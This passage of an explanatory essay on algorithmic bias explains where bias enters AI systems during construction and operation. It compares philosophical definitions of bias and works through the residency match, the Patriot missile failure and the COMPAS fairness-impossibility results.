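# How bias enters AI systems when they are built and when they are used

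## How AI systems are built and run, and where bias can enter

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when its outputs systematically depart from some standard, such as equal error rates for men and women or a law against discrimination. Researchers have found biases in systems that screen job applicants, recognise faces, predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and write text. Most such systems rely on machine learning, in which a program fits a model to a large set of examples and the model then makes predictions about new cases. The data cause many of the problems, but bias can also enter when developers choose what a model predicts and how to test it, and when other people decide what to do with its output. These causes often need different remedies.

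Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two imaginary engineers. One is building a system to detect smiles in photographs and notices that it misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more images of women until the dataset has as many women as men, and the results for women improve. Her co-worker is building a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using a dataset in which a person has rated each candidate. His model classifies women as suitable much less often than men. He also gathers many more examples of women, but the model's behavior does not change.

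The smile detector had too few women to learn from, whereas the hiring model learned from ratings that stood in for candidates' real qualifications, and the raters had treated women differently. If raters give a woman half a point less than an equally qualified man, ten thousand more ratings from similar raters will only make the model's estimate of that half point more exact. Purely random errors matter less because, as Suresh and Guttag note, a model with enough data converges on what it would have learned from correct measurements.

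*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), a revision of the same paper, replaces the smile detector with a model that detects heart attacks and describes the process as a chain of functions. *X* is people's real characteristics, and *Y* is what the developer wants to know about them, which in hiring is whether they can do the job. A sampling function *s* selects people for the dataset. Two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into the recorded versions *X′* and *Y′*, such as a résumé and a rating. Training then produces a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*. Collecting data on more women changes *s*, where the smile detector's fault lay, but doesn't change *t*, the step from ability to rating.

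### The stages, from choosing a task to updating

A company that receives far more job applications than its recruiters can read might build a screener, a system that scores each application between 0 and 1 and ranks the applicants by score. Recruiters would then interview people from the top of the list.

The team building the system has to decide what the score predicts. The company wants people who will do the job well, but its records don't measure that directly, so the team uses a proxy, a substitute it can measure, such as recruiters' past ratings, who received an offer, or who stayed for a year. Suresh and Guttag treat this choice as part of data collection. It should be treated as a separate step, because the team relies on it in all later work without questioning it.

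Next the team collects data, choosing which people to include and which facts to record about them. Past applicants are the obvious source, but if the company used to recruit from a handful of universities, the data will include few people from anywhere else. The team also decides whether to give the model job titles, gaps in employment, postcodes or the full text of a cover letter.

Labelling means attaching to each example the answer the model should learn to give. Sometimes the records already contain this answer, such as whether a person stayed for a year. Otherwise people have to supply it, and the model learns to predict their judgement.

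Before training, the team usually fills in missing values, merges rare categories and then splits the data. In Suresh and Guttag's running example, a system for approving loans, a team with 1,000 examples might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for the final test. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make an objective as small as possible. The objective is usually some average of the gaps between predictions and labels, so the largest group in the data gets the most weight.

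The team then tests the chosen model on the examples it held back, and perhaps also on a benchmark, a public dataset that developers use to compare models. The team also has to choose how to measure the model's performance. Overall accuracy can be high even when the model does badly for a small group.

Releasing a hiring system involves several decisions. Someone must set the cut-off score for an interview, design the screen where recruiters see the ranking, and decide whether it shows reasons or only a number.

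Once the screener is in use, its score is one input to the final decision. Suresh and Guttag write that decision as the output of a further function, *h*, which takes the model's prediction and whatever else the decision-maker knows. Some recruiters may follow the ranking exactly, while others may ignore it. The applicants may differ from those in the training data, or a branch in another country may use the system for jobs its builders never considered.

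After about a year, the company updates the screener with new records. These records show job performance only for people the company hired. Because the screener helped decide who was hired, its earlier outputs have shaped the data for its next version.

The company could skip much of this work and ask a language model, a system that generates text, to assess each application. Another developer would then have done most of the building. In pretraining, that developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, so the text itself serves as the labels. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a model whose data and code are all public. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material strengthened skills such as mathematics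 and coding. Then, in post-training, the model learned from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of several models and found that a preference for stereotyped sentences appears early in pretraining and mostly persists through post-training.

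A language model in use also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before the user writes anything. The model's developer can write some of these instructions, and the company that deploys the model can add more. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployers cannot see what others have added and that end-users usually see none of it. An employer who adds a line about preferring "confident communicators" may change the ranking without retraining the model.

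### Construction and operation

A system's release divides these stages into construction and operation. Construction biases enter through choices people make before release, while operation biases enter through the setting, instructions, users or feedback of a system in use. The division matters in practice because different people often control construction and operation. A vendor can look for construction biases before it sells a screener, but some operation biases arise only when a particular employer starts to use it.

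*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) makes a similar division. It lists five sources of bias, describing three as technical or computational and two as results of inappropriate use or deployment. An older classification, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), has three categories, one of which covers bias that emerges in use. Suresh and Guttag began with five sources, then added deployment bias, and in 2021 added learning bias as a seventh.

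| Classification | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting (from social institutions and practices); technical (from technical constraints) | Emergent (from the context of use) |
| Danks and London | Training data; algorithmic focus (which information the algorithm uses); algorithmic processing (how it computes) | Transfer context (use outside the intended setting); interpretation (misreading of the output) |
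| Suresh and Guttag | Historical (an unjust world, accurately recorded); representation (too few examples of some people); measurement (features or labels that mismeasure some groups); aggregation (one model for groups that differ); learning (modelling choices that widen gaps in performance); evaluation (tests that do not match the people served) | Deployment (use that does not match the problem the model was meant to solve) |

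The placements are approximate. Preexisting bias begins in society before a project starts, but it is listed under construction because that is when it enters the system. The classifications also differ in which stages they cover in detail. Danks and London would classify both imaginary engineers' problems as training data bias, although the two problems needed different remedies. Suresh and Guttag criticize the term "training data bias" as too broad to be useful. Danks and London are more detailed about operation. They distinguish a screener that another country borrows from one whose scores recruiters misread, while Suresh and Guttag put both in a single category. None of the three classifications has a separate category for feedback from outputs to later data.

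A newer scheme, in *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), traces biases to societal prejudices, human subjectivity and technical limitations. Human subjectivity can distort who gets into a dataset, where a developer sets a threshold and how people later misuse the system, so a developer who knows a bias's origin still doesn't know which stage to examine. Maghool and Ceravolo therefore list life-cycle stages as a separate dimension.

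It can be hard to separate construction from operation. Danks and London discuss a self-driving car whose makers intend it for the whole United States but train it only in Pittsburgh, which is a bias in the training data. If someone then uses an American car in Britain, where people drive on the left, the bias comes from the transfer to a new context. But if the makers had intended the car for worldwide use, the same failure in Britain would arguably be a training data bias. The two British cases differ only in what the makers intended, so if a vendor never states which jobs and countries a screener is for, it is difficult to say afterwards whose mistake a failure was. Updating is also hard to classify, because developers do the work but the data come from operation. Biases that arise this way count as operation biases here because the system's use causes them.

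### Counting a screener's mistakes

Claims about bias are often based on a few error rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the company, and somebody could know which of them would do the job well. The counts below are invented.

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Rejected | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome in question, here 200 suitable people out of 1,000, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the screener shortlists, 80 of 800, or 10 percent. The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the screener rejects, 40 of 200, or 20 percent. Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, 160 of 240, or about 67 percent.

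These rates are easy to confuse because the same 80 people appear in two of them, as 10 percent of the unsuitable applicants and as a third of the shortlist. Different parties also care about different errors. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, applicants worry about false negatives, which deny a loan to someone who deserves it, and lenders may worry more about false positives, which cost them money.

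To look for bias, an analyst makes a separate table for each group and compares the rates. The smile engineer did this when she found a higher false negative rate for women. Her co-worker had noticed a gap in the selection rate, the share of each sex that the model called suitable. A company can calculate this rate (24 percent in the table above) without knowing who is really suitable. That is useful in real screening because the company never learns how the 760 rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot calculate the false negative rate from its own records. Even among shortlisted applicants, it finds out only about the people it hires.

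### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

All of these rates concern who gets an interview. A system causes a harm of allocation when it withholds an opportunity, such as an interview, or a resource from some people or groups. It causes a harm of representation when it stigmatises or stereotypes a group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result. Suresh and Guttag, who take the distinction from work by Solon Barocas and colleagues, give the example of a search engine that disproportionately shows advertisements about criminal records when people search for African American names. The advertisements spread a racial stereotype, which is a harm of representation, and they also lead to a harm of allocation if a lender sees them and turns an applicant down because of them.

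A screener mainly risks causing harms of allocation, but a language model that also writes a summary of each applicant could describe women as "supportive" and men as "decisive" even if it ranked them equally. One kind of harm can also lead to the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models were more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. The models' association of a dialect with a kind of person affected which jobs they recommended.

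Researchers have often cited harms of allocation as their motive without measuring them. According to *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024), a survey by Blodgett and colleagues found thirty papers on language technology that were motivated by such harms, but only four of them proposed a way to measure or reduce the harms. All four studied gender bias in classifying people's occupations, which is a different task from choosing whom to hire. The 2024 paper found only two closely related studies that tried to assess bias in ranking résumés. Evidence that a language model prefers stereotyped sentences is therefore a reason to test a résumé screener built on it, but it does not show which applicants the screener would leave off the shortlist.

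## What makes a pattern a bias

A gap between a screener's false negative rates for men and women is a statistical pattern. Calling the gap a bias makes a further claim, and scholars still disagree about what that claim is. The definition matters in practice because a screener with the same scores can be biased under one definition and unbiased under another.

### Three definitions

Under the narrowest definition, which Friedman and Nissenbaum gave in 1996, a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A program that refuses credit to people who rarely pay their bills is not biased, because it discriminates on reasonable grounds. But giving people poor credit ratings because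 they have ethnic surnames would be bias, since a surname has no bearing on whether somebody will repay a loan.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London return to an older, neutral sense in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", whether or not the deviation is unfair. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They imagine an algorithm that will help allocate healthcare and so shape the future population. If the present distribution of care is unjust, its developers might deliberately train it on data that show the distribution they want. They would then be making the algorithm statistically biased in order to keep it morally unbiased. Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it biased if its grounds for treating patients differently were reasonable.

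Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, defends a third definition in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). On his "norm-theoretic" account, bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A norm is a principle about what people ought to do or believe, for example that they should follow the evidence. The word "genuine" excludes standards that somebody merely happens to hold. Suppose a company wants its screener to favour people who resemble its current staff, most of whom are men, and the screener keeps recommending women. Danks and London could describe that as a bias relative to the company's standard. Kelly would count this departure as a bias only if employers really ought to hire people for resembling their current staff, and presumably no employer ought to.

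Kelly also distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", used to criticise, from a non-pejorative sense that applies to things like coins. Even bias in the pejorative sense is not always wrong, all things considered. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) describes terrorists who threaten to murder a basketball referee's family unless he fixes a game. If he obeys, his calls are biased, but he is morally required to make them.

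### Four hard cases

Friedman and Nissenbaum used the examples of a credit glitch and a missile to show the limits of their definition. The coin and referee examples come from the philosophical debate. The verdicts below follow from applying each definition as strictly as its wording allows.

| Case | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random glitch lowers one applicant's credit rating | Not biased | Biased, relative to accuracy | Not biased |
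| A missile system's clock drifts the longer it runs | Not biased | Biased, relative to accuracy | Biased, perhaps only in the non-pejorative sense |
| A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time | Not biased | Biased, relative to even odds | Biased, in the non-pejorative sense |
| A referee makes the same mistake against both teams | Not biased between the teams | Biased, relative to the rules | Biased |

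In the first case, a glitch corrupts one copy of one credit record, and the applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant is treated unjustly, but if the glitch happened again, it would be no more likely to affect that applicant or others of the same ethnicity than anyone else. Friedman and Nissenbaum therefore call the system error-prone but not biased. Danks and London's short definition omits the word "systematic", so read literally it covers the glitch. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) excluded such glitches by defining algorithmic bias as *systematic* deviation relative to some norm or standard.

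Statisticians also count an error as bias only if it is systematic. They define the bias of an estimate as its average over many repetitions minus the true value. If a glitch raises ratings as often and as much as it lowers them, the average stays the same. A glitch that only lowers ratings also lowers the average, so the ratings are biased by the standard of accuracy even if no ethnic group fares worse than another.

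The missile case happened in February 1991, when a battery of Patriots, an American air defence system, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and 28 Americans died. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the software. It found that the tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the system ran, and that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The computer used a Scud's velocity and the time of its last radar detection to predict where it would appear next. According to the full report, GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, the computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. Because a computer cannot store one tenth exactly in binary, converting the count into seconds introduced a small error, which grew with the count. After 100 hours the error was about a third of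 a second, in which time a Scud travels more than 500 metres.

The Patriot's error was systematic and deadly, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias, because the system did not discriminate unfairly. Nothing in it sorted people on unreasonable grounds, although those behind the longest-running batteries had less protection than others. A statistician would still call the predicted positions biased. That usage seems worth keeping, since engineers find and correct such errors in much the same way whether or not they are unfair to anybody.

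Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, uses the example of a biased coin to argue that bias is neither good nor bad in itself. Stage magicians use biased coins to entertain audiences. It is wrong, though, to bet with one against people who assume it is fair. Even odds are the right standard there because people use coins to settle bets, not because of anything in the coin itself. A magician who ordered a coin that favours heads could reasonably complain if it landed heads and tails equally often.

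The hardest case for Kelly's account is a basketball referee who confuses two fouls. A player with the ball who runs into a stationary defender commits charging, but a defender who steps into that player's path too late commits blocking. The referee calls charging in both situations, whichever team has the ball. These mistakes depart systematically from the rules, so the referee is biased on Kelly's account, although most people would call the referee incompetent.

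The intuition depends on the two teams playing alike. If a defender steps in late on one drive to the basket in ten, and the referee wrongly calls each of these against the attacker, a team that drives 30 times suffers three wrong calls and a team that drives 10 times suffers one. The referee favors neither team, but the calls systematically hurt the team that attacks more. Much of the argument about hiring systems concerns this kind of case, because a screener can apply one mistaken rule to every applicant and still do most of its damage to one group.

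### Objections to the norm-theoretic account

The referee is one of several apparent counterexamples to Kelly. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Somebody who regularly reasons "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" repeatedly breaks a rule of logic. Both make systematic mistakes, but in ordinary English we wouldn't call either of them biased.

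Kelly has replied that the account is an explication and was never meant to fit every use of the word. "Explication" is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy concept with a clearer one that is more useful for theory. An explication can depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases, but bad logic and bad refereeing are common, so this departure may be too large to count as marginal.

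Kelly's second possible reply uses the distinction between the two senses of "bias": the mispronouncing speaker is biased only in the sense in which a coin is. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, part of a symposium on the book in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, argues that the distinction cannot rescue the account from its counterexamples, and doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly's response to the critics in the same symposium, defends non-pejorative biases and rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Statisticians and engineers have used "bias" without blame for generations, which favours Kelly on usage. It does less to answer the counterexamples, because people do criticise invalid arguments, so bad logic does not fit easily under the non-pejorative sense.

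The norm of treating like cases alike, which Kelly also discusses, may explain the referee better. Typical biases violate this norm. An admissions officer who rejects a woman and accepts an equally qualified man has treated like cases differently, whereas the confused referee makes the same wrong call for both teams. But Kelly doesn't think the norm always applies. For example, a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay will starve unless it picks one over the other.

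Johnson and Antony also object, and they defend a functional account, which identifies a bias by what it does and mentions no norm. Any body of evidence fits many conclusions, and on their account a bias is an assumption beyond the evidence that systematically steers a mind or a program towards some of them. In Johnson's example, a flat picture of shaded circles is consistent with bumps, hollows or plain ink, but people see bumps and hollows because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. Machine learning needs such assumptions too. Records of a thousand past hires fit endlessly many rules about who does well, so a learning algorithm that preferred none of them could not predict how the next applicant would do. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias.

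Kelly argues in *In Defense of Bias* that many paradigmatic cases of bias are not best understood as gaps in the evidence. This seems true of a rater who reads an excellent work sample and marks it down because a woman wrote it, since the rater had the relevant evidence and judged against it.

An analyst can test a screener without settling this dispute. "Bias" can keep its earlier meaning of a systematic departure from a stated standard, whether or not the departure is unfair. "Unfair bias" can then mean a bias that wrongly disadvantages some people or groups. The definition of "bias" takes "systematic" from Kelly and from Fazelpour and Danks, and it leaves the choice of standard open, as Danks and London do. Friedman and Nissenbaum use "bias" to mean roughly what "unfair bias" means here.

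### The residency match

Friedman and Nissenbaum tried their definition on a system that had faced three accusations of bias. Since the 1950s, a central programme in the United States has assigned graduating medical students to their first hospital jobs, called residencies. Students rank hospitals, hospitals rank students, and an algorithm looks for a stable match, in which no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned match.

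Critics' first complaint was that the algorithm favoured hospitals. A small example shows how it could. Ana prefers City Hospital to Lake Hospital, and Ben prefers Lake to City. Each hospital has one post; City prefers Ben, and Lake prefers Ana. If the hospitals make the offers, City offers its post to Ben and Lake offers its post to Ana. Neither student receives another offer, so both end up with their second choice while both hospitals get their first. If the students apply to the hospitals instead, both students get their first choice and both hospitals get their second. Both outcomes are stable, and the early algorithm always produced the one that suited the hospitals.

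Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted this charge. The tilt was systematic because it settled every conflict of this kind in the hospitals' favour, and being a hospital is not a good reason to be favoured. In 1998 the programme switched to an algorithm in which the students' side makes the proposals. Even so, a systematic bias can affect few people. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson, the economists who designed the new algorithm, estimated that the switch would change the result for only about one applicant in a thousand.

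The second charge concerned students who were married to each other. Under the early rules, they could not rank pairs of jobs. They had to name one partner as the "leading member". The programme placed that partner first, then looked for a job nearby for the other. A couple could not say that they preferred two decent jobs in Boston to one superb job and one poor one. Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted this charge as well, because marriage to another doctor is no reason to give someone a worse chance of a suitable job. When the match began, few medical students were women and such couples were rare. The rules did not keep up as this changed, which makes the case a good example of what Friedman and Nissenbaum call emergent bias.

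The last charge was that the match disadvantaged rural hospitals, which filled far fewer of their posts than urban ones. This pattern was as systematic as the other two, but Friedman and Nissenbaum rejected the charge because the algorithm took no account of location. The match followed students' preferences, which Friedman and Nissenbaum considered a reasonable basis for assigning people to jobs, and many students preferred the big urban teaching hospitals.

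A theorem that Roth published in 1986 supports them. If no couples apply together, a hospital that fails to fill its posts in one stable match receives exactly the same students in every other stable match. No change to the algorithm could have sent more doctors to rural hospitals while keeping the match stable. Whether the empty posts show a bias still depends on what the match is for. If its purpose is to honour what students and hospitals want, rural hospitals have no complaint against it. A health minister who thought the match should send doctors where patients need them could call the empty posts a bias by that standard, but would have to defend the standard.

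### Whether a charge of bias must name its standard

The rural hospitals suggest a general argument:

1. A charge of bias presupposes a standard.
2. Data alone do not choose the standard.
3. So a charge of bias must name the standard it relies on.

Under the functional account, something can count as a bias without reference to any standard, which challenges the first premise. But the word can be used without accusing anyone, as when an engineer says that an algorithm has an inductive bias towards simple rules. Johnson accepts that a neutral theory of bias needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. The premise therefore holds for charges of bias, though not for every use of the word.

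For the second premise, Danks and London cite the shares of women in two American professions: 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both are far from women's share of the population. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the share ought to be and how it came about. Danks and London add that the two gaps may not be equally good evidence, because there is a history of workplace discrimination against women and no comparable history against men.

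The screener from the previous section gives the same result. Suppose its 1,000 applicants are 600 men and 400 women, and it shortlists 168 of the men (28 percent) and 72 of the women (18 percent). Suppose also that 140 of the men and 60 of the women would do the job well, and that it shortlists 112 of those men and 48 of those women. It then rejects 20 percent of the suitable people of each sex. The screener fails a standard of equal selection rates but meets a standard of equal false negative rates. More data would make these percentages more precise but would not show which of them should be equal.

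A developer can check a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, but this standard depends on which outcomes somebody chose to record. Fazelpour and Danks discuss universities that predict "student success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades could hurt their chances of admission or financial aid more than one that predicts second-year grades. Even if both models were accurate, the university would still have to decide which year's grades to use as the measure of success.

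Once someone has supplied a standard, data can refute a claim of bias or show that a gap is too small to matter. An unexpected pattern can also prompt such a claim, since it may lead people to think of a standard they had never put into words. Fazelpour and Danks mention projects that treat bias in algorithms as a signal of previously unnoticed injustices in the world.

People who make a charge of bias don't always need to name the standard they mean, but they should be able to, and they should name it whenever their audience might assume another. Fans who call a referee biased don't need to explain the standard, because everybody knows that referees should be impartial between the teams. Roles often set the standard. In an example of Kelly's that Public Discourse reports, a judge who is sure before the trial that the defendant is guilty is biased, but the same person could be equally sure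 as a witness who saw the crime and not be biased. Hiring software has no such settled role. A recruiter may expect it to find the best performers, a rejected applicant may expect equal treatment, and a lawyer will have a statute in mind. Danks and London call a bare accusation of bias "uninformative", because it leaves out the size and source of the deviation and whether the deviation is objectionable.

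Naming a standard does not settle whether a system is biased, because others may reject the standard. Some people think a self-driving car should count all lives equally, while others think it may give its passengers extra weight. Danks and London point out that any design will therefore seem biased to somebody. Kelly's account of bias predicts such disputes. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses it to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one, because each side judges the other by norms it takes to be genuine. A vendor can also choose a standard that its product is sure to meet. The claim that a product is "unbiased" is therefore of little use to buyers unless they know which standard the vendor used and have a reason to accept it.

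### A system, or a system in use

Fazelpour and Danks argue that software can be biased before anyone uses it. They reject what they call the neutrality thesis, which holds that an algorithm is only mathematics and, like a hammer, can be used in a biased way but cannot itself be biased. The thesis may seem to follow if bias is relative to a standard and the right standard depends on what people use a system for. But developers optimise a model for some measure of success, which builds in the judgement that this kind of success matters more than others. Before anyone switches it on, a screener trained to predict recruiters' ratings already favours whatever those recruiters liked.

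Fazelpour and Danks hold that the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Even within one university, it can harm or help the same students, depending on how the predictions are used. If a model predicts low grades for minority students, they lose places when the university uses the predictions to decide admissions, but gain help when it uses them to decide who gets extra tutoring.

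Whether a procedure is biased also depends on the society in which it is used. Johnson imagines an evaluator, Dr. R, who hides every applicant's gender and looks only at standardised test scores. Johnson argues that this procedure can amount to a gender bias if women score lower because they have less access to preparation, but that it would not in a society where everyone could prepare equally well.

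The Patriot's faulty arithmetic was in the code from the start, but its effect depended on how long the system had been running. GAO noted that nobody had used the Patriot against Scuds before or expected it to operate continuously for long periods. Two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran, Israeli data had shown some loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. The Army modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

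The example of a biased coin suggests how to reconcile these observations. People call a coin biased even while it sits in a drawer, meaning that it would favour heads if somebody tossed it. Similarly, a screener can be biased before its release, meaning that it would systematically depart from a given standard if a particular kind of employer used it on a particular kind of applicant. The tendency belongs to the system, but nobody can state it fully without describing a use. A vendor who tests a screener on applications for sales jobs in Ohio learns something about how it behaves in that use, but an employer who wants to hire nurses in Scotland would need another test.

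## When two standards of fairness conflict

The previous section's screener met one standard of fairness, equal false negative rates, but failed another, equal selection rates. In 2016 a dispute about software used in American courts led several researchers to prove that a model usually cannot meet certain popular standards at the same time.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. It uses a questionnaire that asks about topics such as prior arrests, work and housing, but not about race. Courts in many parts of the United States have used the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

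In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest as reoffending, although arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
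|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders with a low-risk score) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both races. Flores and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's conclusion, pointing out that COMPAS was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of higher-risk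 defendants of each race had reoffended, but still objected to the racial gap in the test's mistakes. The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which of them should be equal across races.

Some critics thought the reporters' cut-off was too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried a higher one and still found a large gap in error rates. The gap in false positives also persisted among defendants with few prior arrests. More seriously, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. This inflated the base rates and the precision in the table but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

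### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova's main result is that a gap of this kind was unavoidable. The hiring screener can show why. In a group of *N* applicants, a share *p* would do the job well. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision.

1. The screener shortlists every suitable person except those it wrongly rejects, so the shortlist contains *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) suitable people.
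2. A share PPV of the shortlist is suitable, so for each suitable person on it there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Multiplying this by the number in step 1 gives the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist.
3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the number of unsuitable applicants, which is *N* × (1 − *p*).

*N* cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

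If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the base rate is 50 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
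| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The company can remove this gap only by creating another. If it shortlists 120 more unsuitable people from group B, the false positive rates match, but precision in group B falls to 50 percent. If it instead keeps precision at 80 percent and cuts group A's false positive rate to 5 percent, it has to reject 400 of the 500 suitable people in group A. (There is one odd exception. A screener that never shortlists an unsuitable person has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.)

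Chouldechova calculated a similar trade-off for COMPAS. With precision at 59 percent for both races, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants would have meant missing around 70 percent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 percent.

False positives matter more in court than in hiring, because they can put people in jail. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences were a year in jail and no jail time, ProPublica's error rates imply that among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

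### The result for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores between 0 and 1, which does not depend on where anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome, and the same holds for every other score.
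- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members who have the outcome, and *x* the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, seven of every ten people who score 0.7 have the outcome, and those ten scores also add up to seven. The two totals match at every score, so the group's average score must equal its base rate, which means *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, *x* = 1 − *y*, and in a group with a base rate of 20 percent, *x* = (1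 − *y*)/4. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, and both equations hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Everyone with the outcome must then score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. A score that meets all three conditions may still be useless, since giving every applicant the same score would meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a judge who estimated risks without software would face the same conflict.

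### What the theorem leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up, and their proof does not imply that every choice is equally good. As with the predicted grades in the previous section, the best choice depends largely on how the score is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a higher false positive rate seems unfair to Black prisoners if a high score keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services. A compromise may also be better than requiring exact equality on one measure. Chouldechova found that allowing precision for Black and white defendants to differ by as little as 5 percentage points made a wide range of error rates possible.

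Reducing bias is also consistent with the theorem. Suppose the company in the worked example starts using a good work sample test, and precision rises from 80 to 95 percent while the false negative rate stays at 20 percent. The false positive rates fall to about 4 percent in group A and 1 percent in group B. Group A's rate is still four times group B's, but the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to about 3.

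Many real systems also have room to improve before they run into the trade-off. A screener that has learned to mark down women's applications may be both less accurate and less fair than it could be, and correcting it need not reduce either accuracy or fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The theorem does not excuse a developer who leaves such a model uncorrected.

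### Hedden's coins

Some scholars have concluded from these results that unfairness is inevitable. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) disagrees, arguing in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of the conflicting criteria were never requirements of fairness.

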